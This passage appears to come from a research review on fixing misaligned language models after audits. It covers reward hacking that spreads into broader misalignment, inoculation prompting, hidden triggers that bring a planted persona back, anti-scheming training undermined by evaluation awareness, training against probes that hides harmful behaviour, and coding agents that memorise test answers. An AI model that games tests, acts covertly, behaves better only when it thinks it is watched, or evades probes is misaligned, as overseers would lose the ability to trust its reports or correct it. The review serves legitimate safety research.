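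Anthropic then tried several remedies. The figures here come from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary safety training with human feedback on chat-style prompts removed all the misalignment on chat-style tests, but up to 70% remained on agentic tests, where the model carries out a task over many steps. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the hack is allowed, cut misalignment by 75 to 90%. According to a summary by Yudelson and Ivanov in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, preventing the hacks also worked, as did more diverse safety training.

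The safety-training result closely fits the definition of a cover-up, because a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that the training had fully worked.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution couldn't pass. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, including whether the model will frame a colleague for a legal violation to expand its role. Models that learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained in a version of the environment without the loopholes scored lower. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also scored lower, although they still cheated.

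Other replications found less misalignment to prevent. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models at the UK AI Security Institute that cheated consistently but became misaligned only in some runs, and inoculation prompting had no clear benefit. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models on a wider range of hacks, without describing the hacks to them first, and found essentially no broader misalignment. Both models do become misaligned when they learn directly from bad examples, so they aren't immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that synthetic documents may prime a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait tied to a malicious character.

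Closing the loopholes is the remedy most like a fix based on an audit, but these researchers closed them before the model had learned to cheat, whereas a company acting on an audit has a model that already cheats. These results suggest that the wider misalignment won't develop if the company restarts from an earlier checkpoint in the repaired environment. Continuing to train the faulty model would be more like Anthropic's safety training, after which much of the misalignment remained.

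### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

Inoculation prompting requests an unwanted behavior during training so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. In a toy example from *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, but the developer wants the model to learn only the capitals. The developer adds the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training. Without that instruction, the trained model answers in English, in capitals. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general habits.

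Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper that is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a mathematical version. Training pushes a trait towards the level that the reward favours, whatever the prompt, and only part of the change carries over when the prompt is gone. In simplified form:

trait level after training, without the prompt = T₀ + k(T* − Tₚ)

T₀ is how often the untrained model shows the trait without the prompt, Tₚ is how often it does so with the prompt, T* is the level that training favours, and k is the share of the change that carries over.

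Suppose a model hacks 5% of the time by default and the reward favours hacking 95% of the time. Ordinary training raises the model's hacking rate to 95%. If an inoculation prompt already makes the untrained model hack 85% of the time, training adds only 10 points. If 80% of that increase carries over once the prompt is removed (k = 0.8), the model then hacks 13% of the time. A weaker prompt that raises hacking only to 25% before training would leave the final rate at 61%. This fits the finding by Wichers and colleagues that prompts work better when they elicit the bad behaviour more strongly. With a low k, however, the skills the developer wanted may also fail to carry over.

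With the prompt, however, the model still hacks 95% of the time. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found the same difference in two small Qwen models, which hacked nearly 100% of the time during training and almost never after the researchers removed the extra instruction. Whether this counts as removing the cause depends on what else can bring the behaviour back.

#### When the cues return

Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies by adding cues from the training data to the test. Much of their work used insecure code as training data. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 become broadly misaligned when they are trained to write such code without warning the user. The standard test asks open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The modified test asks the same questions but tells the model to format its answers as a Python string, a format that resembles the code in the training data.

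| Remedy | Standard test | Test with training cues |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chat (GPT-4o) | Under 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% misaligned |
| Training on 10,000 harmless chats after the insecure code (GPT-4o) | Near zero | 0.41% misaligned |
| Inoculation against a planted Hitler persona (GPT-4.1) | At most 1% claim to be Hitler, in seven of ten runs | Nearly 100% claim to be Hitler |

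The remedies differ much more in effect than the shared label "conditional misalignment" suggests. Mixing in harmless data hid the fault from the standard test, but much of it still appeared when the cue was present. Later training on harmless data nearly removed it. With the cue, 0.41% of answers were still bad, about ten times the rate without it. But that is only about one answer in 240, and most of the bad answers came from two of the eight questions.

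Models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. In models inoculated against the persona, the inoculation prompt later triggered it far more reliably than that. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the inoculation prompt, also brought the persona back at substantial rates. A developer who tested only the exact training prompt would have missed this.

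These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, usually on answers that another model had written. Anthropic used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, which included written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers and including reasoning both help. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, the exact inoculation prompt triggered misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training data with reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's 75 to 90% figure may therefore hold up better than the Hitler result implies. But Anthropic measured it without the inoculation prompt, so it doesn't show how the model behaves when it sees a similar prompt again.

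### Training a model not to scheme

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt, with Apollo Research, to remove a more general disposition. The teams trained versions of the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of principles against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

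The tests covered 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, and different researchers had built them separately from the training tasks. The behaviour became rare in these new settings, which meets one part of the definition of a cure. On a separate test made to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, deception fell less, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that it measured the two results differently and doesn't fully understand the gap.

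Some of the improvement may depend on evaluation awareness, since the models recognised tests more often after the training. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the models' reasoning partway through a task. Removing remarks about being tested increased covert actions, and inserting such remarks reduced them.

The training probably did more than make o3 better at recognising tests. Suppose that was its only effect, and that o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test. For the rate of covert action to fall from 13% to 0.4%, the share of attempts in which o3 fails to recognise the test would have to fall by a factor of about 32. It would then have to recognise the test in at least 97% of attempts, which is an extreme requirement. We can't infer from this how o3 behaves in the deployments that look least like tests, which matter most.

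Golechha and colleagues found a similar effect in an open model that had learned to cheat. When they placed sentences before the test instructions, those that mentioned an evaluation lowered the model's misalignment score more than those that told it to behave well. They tested only two models and are not confident in the effect.

OpenAI's check also depends on the reasoning being an honest record. The company says this works only if training puts no optimisation pressure on the reasoning. But the anti-scheming training taught the models to quote the principles as they reasoned, and a commenter under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* objects that OpenAI uses this kind of training without having shown that it avoids obfuscation. The objection is fair by OpenAI's own standard, because a model that has learned to write about honesty may do so even if it is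 not honest.

### Choosing a fix from an internal finding

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) contains the experiment closest to an audit-informed fix. Xiao and Aranguri compared answers from OLMo 2, an open language model with published training data, before and after preference training. For each of a set of user prompts, they fed both answers to the earlier version of the model and calculated the difference in its activations. They did the same for each training pair, calculating the difference from the rejected answer to the preferred one. They then grouped the prompts and pairs whose activation differences had the same direction, and read the groups.

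One group revealed a fault that Xiao and Aranguri hadn't been looking for. The model refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. The matching training pairs wrongly marked the harmful answer as preferred. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 pairs by how closely each matched the fault, either removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and retrained the model from the checkpoint before preference training. Removing the pairs cut harmful answers by 63%, to 2.9%, while swapping their labels cut them by 78%, to 1.7%.

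Removing the pairs tests the diagnosis better than swapping their labels. The resulting fall in harmful answers is strong evidence that the bad labels caused much of the fault. Swapping the labels also trains the model to refuse, so the extra improvement may come from that training outweighing whatever cause remains.

The repair did not remove the fault entirely. Both figures come from prompts of the same form, a harmful request followed by a harmless instruction, so they don't show whether some other trigger still works. The repair didn't directly damage the tool, because the tool read the activations of the earlier checkpoint, which the repair didn't change. But the remaining bad pairs are mostly ones that the tool ranked low, so a second search with the same tool should find a smaller share of them.

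*DataShield* (2026) similarly ranks training examples, using an internal direction for compliance. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 riskiest examples made two models much easier to attack, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 safest preserved their safety, so the ranking carries information about risk. Comparing these extremes is an easier test than a real repair, where a company would want to keep most of the data between them.

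#### Filtering, steering and penalties on the same fault

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, compared a penalty with other interventions. They planted traits such as overconfidence and conflict avoidance in Llama-3.1-8B by changing the answers to 5% of its training prompts, then tried to stop preference training from teaching them. In one condition they changed the reward to

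r′ = r − λs

where s is an internal score for the trait and λ sets the size of the penalty. This is training against a tool. In other conditions they filtered out the tokens that carried the trait, used an inoculation prompt, or steered the model's activations during training.

All four methods substantially reduced the traits, but filtering was the least reliable for diffuse ones. A trait like overconfidence is spread across a whole answer, so there is no small set of words to delete. Filtering, the method that most resembles a careful human repair, therefore did not always work best. But Bhalla and colleagues judged success by how often the answers showed the trait, and they knew which trait to look for because they had planted it. Their comparison is therefore better evidence of how well each method suppresses behaviour than of what it does to the audit tool.

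#### Persona vectors and concept removal

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that stands for a character trait, such as sycophancy. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) calculates one for "evil" by taking the model's average activations under instructions to be evil and subtracting the average under instructions to be helpful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers can use such vectors to monitor a model, screen training data for examples that would shift its character, and prevent the shift during training.

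For prevention, developers add the vector to the model's activations during training, so the weights don't need to move in that direction to fit the data. They remove the vector before deployment. Concept ablation fine-tuning instead removes a concept's direction from the activations throughout training, so the model has to learn the task without it.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods across nine set-ups and five model families. Each set-up had one trait to keep and one to suppress, because otherwise a method that stopped the model from learning anything would look successful. On average, adding the vector and inoculation prompting each gave a better trade-off between the two goals than removing the concept did. Inoculation prompting did badly when a prompt couldn't bring out the unwanted trait. In one case, the model refused to produce hate speech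 even when the inoculation prompt asked for it, so the prompt gave no protection against learning it. Adding the vector worked in two of the three set-ups where prompting couldn't bring out the trait.

Riché and colleagues also tested their own method, which first trains a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted trait. They attach these weights while the model learns its task and discard them afterwards. The simplest version left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting, but kept less of the wanted trait. The confidence intervals were wide, so the ranking could change in other set-ups.

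Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives a reason to expect some forms of concept removal to fail, using the example of a model that learns arithmetic from text written in pirate slang. Deleting the pirate direction from each training update doesn't work for long, because the data still rewards pirate talk and the model finds another way to represent it. Nanda argues that an intervention works much more easily when the model has another good way to do the task, because the intervention then only needs to be harder to break than the alternative is to learn.

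For the coding model, this implies that deleting a "cheating" direction will probably fail if the model can still access the test file and can't find honest solutions. Deletion is more likely to work if honest code can earn the same reward. Moving the file changes those incentives directly, an advantage that doesn't depend on how the model represents cheating.

### Frozen and retrained probes

Nanda expects that developers who train against a frozen probe can fit a new one afterward, and worries more about training against a probe that they regularly retrain.

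*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested training against a fixed probe and against one that the researchers updated after every change to the model, using the same labelled examples each time. The starting models complied with harmful requests and included a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal behaviour removed. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored its activations, and training pushed that score below a threshold while a second loss term kept the model close to its original behaviour on harmless tasks.

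When models were trained against frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers, scoring above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale. The training had hidden the symptom without removing the cause. A newly fitted probe could still detect harmfulness, as Nanda had expected. Training against updated probes sharply reduced harmful answers. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-14B, honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them.

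Nanda's greater worry did not come true here. On models trained against updated probes, fresh linear probes reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty they reached 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before training.

The harmless behaviour also survived an attack that defeats ordinary safety training. Standard Llama 3 8B refuses harmful requests, but deleting its refusal directions raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76. The same procedure changed the scores of the models trained on updated probes by at most 0.07. These models had little refusal behaviour to delete, because explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their responses. When asked how to make a bomb, one treated "bomb" as the name of a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others produced broken text. The training therefore removed much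 of the harmful behaviour but didn't teach the models to decline clearly. The honesty training, by contrast, left answers coherent.

The AUC figures also measure only how well the fresh probes separated harmful from harmless texts in a labelled dataset. An auditor wants to know whether a probe will catch the misbehaviour this particular model still produces, which may look quite different from the harmful texts in that dataset.

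The experiment also doesn't rule out damage from longer training. A commenter on Nanda's post argued that a model that has moved its representation of a concept once, in a way that a new linear probe can follow, will probably do so again. Nanda replied that repeated retraining will eventually break developers' ability to probe, because it puts much more pressure on whether the concept can be probed. The result from updated probes supports the commenter so far, but the study leaves stronger optimisation as an open question.

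### How to check a repair

The check that takes the least effort is to train a new probe on the repaired model. If the old probe no longer detects the fault but the new one does, the repair moved the signal without removing the fault. However, training the new probe requires examples of misbehaviour, which may be rare after a repair or come from the old model. The check also doesn't work if the repair has made the concept hard for any linear probe to find.

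Using a different kind of tool reduces some of that risk. Nanda notes that non-linear probes may still work when linear ones fail, and that activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, may still work when both kinds of probe fail. Goodfire likewise proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would add evidence from outside the activations. None of this helps much if all the tools were trained on the same labels or the same few examples of the fault.

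Developers should also test outside the repaired setting, and experiments by Dubiński and colleagues show why a large general test suite may not be enough. Their models passed until the prompt contained a particular cue, which someone who didn't know the training data would be unlikely to guess. Engineers making an audit-informed fix are more likely to guess the cue because they know what they changed. For the coding model, they could ask unrelated questions in a format that resembles the old test file, and also request code in new languages.

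The most demanding check is to reintroduce the suspected cause. Engineers can put the test file back within reach and see whether the repaired model uses it, or resume training with the loophole open. Jose and Stastny did something similar with models trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models seemed to have adopted this belief. They endorsed it when asked, applied it to related questions and defended it in debate. But after further training in an environment that rewarded cheating, they were more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36. Although the models had passed every behavioural test for the belief, it did not protect them from the later training and may have made its effects worse.

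A relapse in this check doesn't prove that the repair only hid the fault, because almost any model will learn to cheat if training rewards cheating for long enough. The engineers need to compare the repaired model with one that never had the fault. If the repaired model starts cheating much sooner, or misbehaves more widely when it does, the repair probably left part of the cause in place.

#### Measuring how tools fail together

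All of these checks depend on a held-out tool being able to detect what the original one misses. One proposed experiment would test this directly. Researchers would take several methods of detecting misalignment and a set of models with known faults, then train the models against one method. They would measure how much the bad behaviour fell and how much worse the other methods became at detecting what remained.

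In an early result of this kind, from Wong and colleagues, the three AI judges kept out of training lost on average about three quarters as much accuracy as the judge that supplied the penalty. All the judges were language models reading the same answers, so their errors were likely to overlap. The training against updated probes gives a more hopeful hint, since linear probes still worked after models had trained against non-linear ones, but the two kinds of probe are also similar. A fuller experiment would include probes, reasoning monitors and behavioural tests together.

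The same design could compare penalties with repairs if engineers used one method's findings to repair a second group of models. Researchers would have to match the two groups on the amount of remaining misbehaviour, because a successful repair leaves fewer and perhaps harder cases, which would make every tool look worse.

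## Evidence from repeated selection on the same test

Nobody has run that experiment on audits, but machine learning researchers have long experience with reusing the same test. A company that restarts training until a model passes its audit is reusing a test, and so is a team that tries one repair after another.

Reusing a test can mislead a developer in two ways. The developer may overfit the sample by choosing a model that happens to do well on the particular items in the test. Testing on new items of the same kind would reveal the mistake. Or the developer may exploit a flaw in the measure, such as a probe's blind spot. New items wouldn't help, because the probe would give wrong results on those too. The reassuring evidence from benchmarks is nearly all about overfitting the sample, but audits are exposed to both problems.

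### Picking the best of n

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when developers optimise a flawed measure. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, then used the proxies to improve a language model's answers, either by reinforcement learning on the proxy's score or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

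With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods. Roughly, α is how fast the answers improve at first, and β is how fast that improvement shrinks with further optimisation. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation.

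Best-of-n can move the distribution of answers only so far:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives about 1.4 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n in the experiment. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound. The true distance is smaller if, for example, the model often writes the same answer twice, because there are then fewer distinct answers to choose from.

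The same bound applies to a company that trains 20 models and keeps the one with the lowest probe score. This choice shifts the distribution of models by at most 2.0 nats and can't make any outcome more than 20 times as likely as before. If one training run in 10,000 produces a model with a rare, well-hidden fault, at most one selected model in 500 will have it, whereas training against the probe has no such limit on how much more common the fault can become.

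Two responses with the same KL do not necessarily do the same damage. Gao and colleagues warn against assuming that they do, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to spoil them. Some changes, such as a new habit of phrasing, add KL without affecting either score. A small, well-aimed change can have a large effect while adding little KL. Suppose a model changes on only 1 prompt in 100, where it now always gives an answer that it used to give one time in 1,000. The divergence is 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07 nats, a twentieth of what picking the best of ten can produce. If that prompt is the one that lets the model cheat, the damage is much greater than one would expect from such a small divergence.

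When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more similar. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold but reached a higher gold score at its peak. This weakens the case that selection is inherently gentle. If a company could restart until the probe's reading was as low as a penalty would make it, these results give little reason to expect a more honest model than the penalty would produce. Restarts are safer mainly because a company can't run many of them. Each additional nat takes nearly three times as many samples, and a laboratory can't train 60,000 frontier models the way it can generate 60,000 answers.

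A recent follow-up asked how much selection a proxy can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Raising K much beyond log M therefore gains nothing and risks harm. Their theory also includes a factor p for how much of the data bears on a given prompt, which turns log M into log pM. Constants aside, 600 fully relevant comparisons would support choosing among about 1,600 candidates. If only 1% were relevant, they would support choosing among about 16. A probe fitted to general examples of deception may be closer to the second case when a company uses it on one particular kind of hard-coding.

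Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern with an idealised form of reinforcement learning. But that method only reweights answers the original model had already written, so it doesn't test what happens when training produces answers the original model would never have given.

### What theory predicts about reuse

How much a developer can overfit a test depends on whether they choose all the models in advance. Suppose they use a test with n items to check k models. If they chose all k beforehand, the largest error in the measured scores grows like √(log k / n). If each model depends on earlier results, the worst-case error grows like √(k/n), as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) explain in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. For 20 models and 1,000 items, these errors are about 0.05 and 0.14, ignoring constant factors. If the measured failure rate is 10%, the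 true rate could then be 15% in the first case and 24% in the second.

Someone could reach the worst case on a yes-or-no test by submitting many sets of random answers, keeping the sets that score above half, and answering each question by majority vote among them. Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final score can be high even though nobody has learned anything about the subject.

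Dwork and colleagues showed that adding noise to each reported score keeps a test reliable through many more adaptive checks. They also proved that the amount of data needed can depend more on the number of rounds of adaptation than on the number of checks. A team that plans ten repairs in advance and audits them together uses one round, but designing each repair after seeing the last result takes ten. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents a reusable test set based on such ideas, which lets an analyst validate several times without collecting new data.

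### What happened on Kaggle and ImageNet

Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. One of them, Moritz Hardt, later helped Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues check this in 120 Kaggle competitions for *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Kaggle divides each test set in two. Teams see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. A large gap between the two scores would suggest overfitting.

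There was little overfitting to the public test sets. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, teams made 24,532 submissions against 59,657 public test items. The worst-case formula gives an error of 0.64, which would make public scores nearly worthless, while the formula for models fixed in advance gives 0.013. Among the top tenth of submissions, public and private scores differed by about one percentage point. In competitions scored by accuracy, possible overfitting among the best entries was typically below one percentage point.

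The exceptions are more worrying for audits. One competition had a public test set of 90 items. Another had about 4,000, but all were brain recordings from the same seven people. In a third, the public and private test sets were not random samples of the same data.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether years of human tuning had overfitted models to two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They built new test sets by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Every model scored lower on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

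The better models tended to lose less accuracy on the new tests. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each point gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the replication had matched the difficulty of the images. After they corrected it, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, so reuse can have done little damage.

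Later work mostly agrees, but automated search can sometimes overfit. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches over training settings and found no such overfitting in about 60% of them. It was usually mild in the rest, but some searches chose settings that did worse on new data than the defaults.

One explanation for why people did so much better than the worst case is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best, so most small fluctuations in test scores never influence them. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes another, which is that models trained for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, leaving less noise to exploit. Roelofs and colleagues add that genuine progress was easier in these competitions than substantial overfitting. The equivalent for a repair would be that fixing a fault is easier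 than hiding it, which the benchmark studies can't establish.

### How much the audit reveals

An audit-informed fix needs a detailed finding, but detailed feedback also makes a test easier to overfit. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, demonstrated this on four benchmarks for language models. They built thousands of random rules for deciding which of two existing models answers each question. They then used the benchmark's feedback to select the rules that seemed to do well and combined those by majority vote.

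When the feedback reported only new records in the overall score, the combined system was a false winner, ranking first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones, in an average of 49% of trials. When the feedback gave task-by-task results for every rule that no earlier rule had matched or beaten on every task, the average was 95%. On one benchmark, the rate rose from under 1% to 99%.

Their theory gives a similar result. With k submissions and a fixed number of criteria, the required test size grows only with log k. Once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of log k, the required size grows with √k. A report on deception, sabotage, sycophancy and a dozen other traits may therefore be much less reusable than a single score.

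This deliberate attack used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. A team that tries ten repairs is far below that range. Splitting the audit's test cases in half would still be sensible. Engineers could study every flagged attempt in one half and learn only whether the model passed on the other. Twenty pass-or-fail answers carry at most 20 bits, and *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) shows that limiting the information used to make a choice also limits the bias in the result, even when nobody can describe how the analyst chose.

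### Choosing among private variants

Chatbot Arena publicly ranks models using votes from users, who compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. Some developers could test several variants privately and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this and found that testing 20 variants raised the top score by about 50 points. If the Arena's points work like chess ratings, a model with a 50-point lead would win about 57% of comparisons.

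The variants in the simulation differed in real skill, so some of the gain may be genuine. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the split. When true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the share of an apparent gain that is real is

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

If half the variation between variants is noise, 25 of the 50 points are real. The same formula applies to a company that restarts training and keeps the model with the lowest probe score. A developer can estimate the noise by running the audit twice on each model with different prompts, but this won't reveal a problem that both runs miss.

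The result with twenty private variants also shows that selection that outsiders can't see is enough to create a large bias, even without years of reuse or clever adaptation. This is why the number of failed runs matters for the odds that a passing model is aligned.

### Where audits differ from benchmarks

Developers repeat audits far less often than Kaggle teams submit entries, which favours audits. But the number of test items matters as well, and audit items may not be independent. Suppose an audit has 1,000 transcripts from 20 scenarios, with 50 transcripts each. If the model usually behaves alike throughout a scenario, with a correlation of 0.5, the standard survey formula gives an effective sample of

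1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 39

The Kaggle competition with seven people's brain recordings had the same weakness. The table applies the two error formulas to these cases, constants aside.

| Case | Checks | Effective test items | Error if the models are fixed in advance | Worst case if each depends on earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with independent transcripts | 20 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
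| Kaggle insurance competition | 24,532 | 59,657 | 0.013 | 0.64 |
| Audit with 20 scenarios | 20 | 39 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Automated repair with independent transcripts | 500 | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

In the audit with 20 scenarios, the error is too large for a clean result to be strong evidence, even for models chosen in advance. Adding transcripts from the same scenarios would hardly reduce that error, so the company would need new scenarios.

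Audits also lack known answers. Recht and colleagues could collect new photographs and have people label them, and Kaggle held the correct answers for its private test items. A company can't easily collect new examples of deception from a model that may not be deceptive, and its labels often come from the tool it is trying to check. A held-out tool is the nearest substitute for Kaggle's private score, but its errors may overlap with the first tool's.

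Recht and colleagues split the change in an image classifier's score into the effects of test reuse, random sampling, and differences between the old and new data. They could argue that reuse contributed little because the gap between old and new scores didn't widen for later models. Unlike image classifiers, language models may show evaluation awareness and behave better when they recognise a test, as the anti-scheming study found. If repairs make a model better at recognising tests, the gap between its behaviour in audits and in deployment widens with each repair. The formulas above don't cover this because they assume that deployment looks like the test.

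The history of benchmarks suggests that people rarely overfit a large test badly when they make a moderate number of changes guided by coarse scores. An audit with few independent scenarios doesn't meet those conditions, and even a large audit can have a flaw that lets a repair improve the score without fixing the underlying problem.

### Agents that run the research

Much of the protection in human repairs comes from people working slowly, and AI agents can remove it by making many attempts quickly. In the earlier example of blind repairs, an agent that makes 50 attempts is over 99% likely to produce a model that passes the test, but the chance that this model is cured is still 20%.

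Agents already do this kind of work on ordinary metrics. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes an agent that improved the main metric on held-out data in 28 of 100 production pipelines. For one recommendation model, the agent ran 49 trials.

More iterations haven't always led to more overfitting. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude-based agents develop models on eight datasets for up to several hundred iterations. The agents saw only a validation score after each attempt, and performance on hidden data tracked that score throughout. Agents did just as well when they were told only whether an attempt had beaten the previous best. A company could therefore probably withhold detailed scores from agents that repair models without slowing them much.

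By contrast, when the agents could read the validation data and had instructions to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs", they often trained on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. In several of these tasks, Bertran and colleagues had made overfitting easier by shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels, so the rate is weak evidence about normal use.

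An agent may not need such instructions. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two coding agents tried to improve the same metric in three runs each, with nothing to stop them from memorising the test. One kept its solutions simple, while the other memorised between 19 and 41 test answers in every run. Telling the agents about a separate test set stopped the memorising, but not their drive to improve the metric. Three runs per agent on one task are too few to show how common the behaviour is, but a company that hands repairs to an agent should assume that the agent will exploit whatever access it has.

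Some apparent overfitting by agents was caused by bad measurement. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 30 Kaggle competitions for 72 hours. When the agents chose their own data splits and reported their own scores, their average rank was at the 57th percentile after 24 hours and the 56th after 72. With fixed splits, hidden labels and outside scoring, it rose from the 72nd percentile to the 76th over the same period. Choosing the final model on data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on untouched data, so the agents had hardly overfitted. Lucky splits and faulty scoring code had misled them. The researchers add that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

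*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that picking the truly best candidate was harder when an agent restarted independently each time. A plausible reason, which the study didn't test, is that the agent designed a new validation split at each restart, so scores from different restarts weren't comparable. A company that restarts training should therefore give every model the same audit, even though a fixed audit is easier to overfit.

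All these safeguards protect against overfitting a sample, but they don't make an agent check whether the metric measures the right thing. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports that an agent never questioned its metric, even when it could see others and had an explanation of why each one mattered. People who checked its work between runs caught this early and added competing criteria. If an agent repaired the coding model using the deception probe's reading as its metric, it might find hundreds of changes that lower the reading, and somebody would still have to notice that the model was hard-coding.

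Bertran and colleagues also offer a way to check an agent's repairs. They compressed each agent's strategy into a short prompt and gave it to a fresh agent that had no access to the validation data. When the strategies were honest, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints with 32-token prompts. Gains from exploiting the validation data did not carry over to the fresh agent. A 128-token version of the test caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

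A company could do the same with a repair. It would describe the change in a sentence or two, have a fresh team apply it to the original model without seeing the audit, and run the audit on the result. A repair like "move the test file out of reach and add tests with fresh inputs" should work again. Forty small adjustments that each happened to lower the probe's reading probably wouldn't fit in the description. But "train the model to write about honesty before it starts" is also short, and if it lowers the reading once without fixing the problem, it will probably do so every time.

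## Researchers' arguments over acting on audit findings

A repair that only hides a fault can be as short and repeatable as one that removes it, so developers need another basis for deciding how to act on a finding. Researchers argued about this publicly in early 2026, after critics attacked Goodfire for investing in ways to use interpretability during training. Goodfire compares training a model to driving a bus, where interpretability lets developers watch the road instead of the rear-view mirror and Goodfire's algorithms reconnect the steering wheel. The critics want to keep interpretability for a final inspection, and they doubt that the same tool can both guide training and do that inspection.

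### Whether internals are a special case

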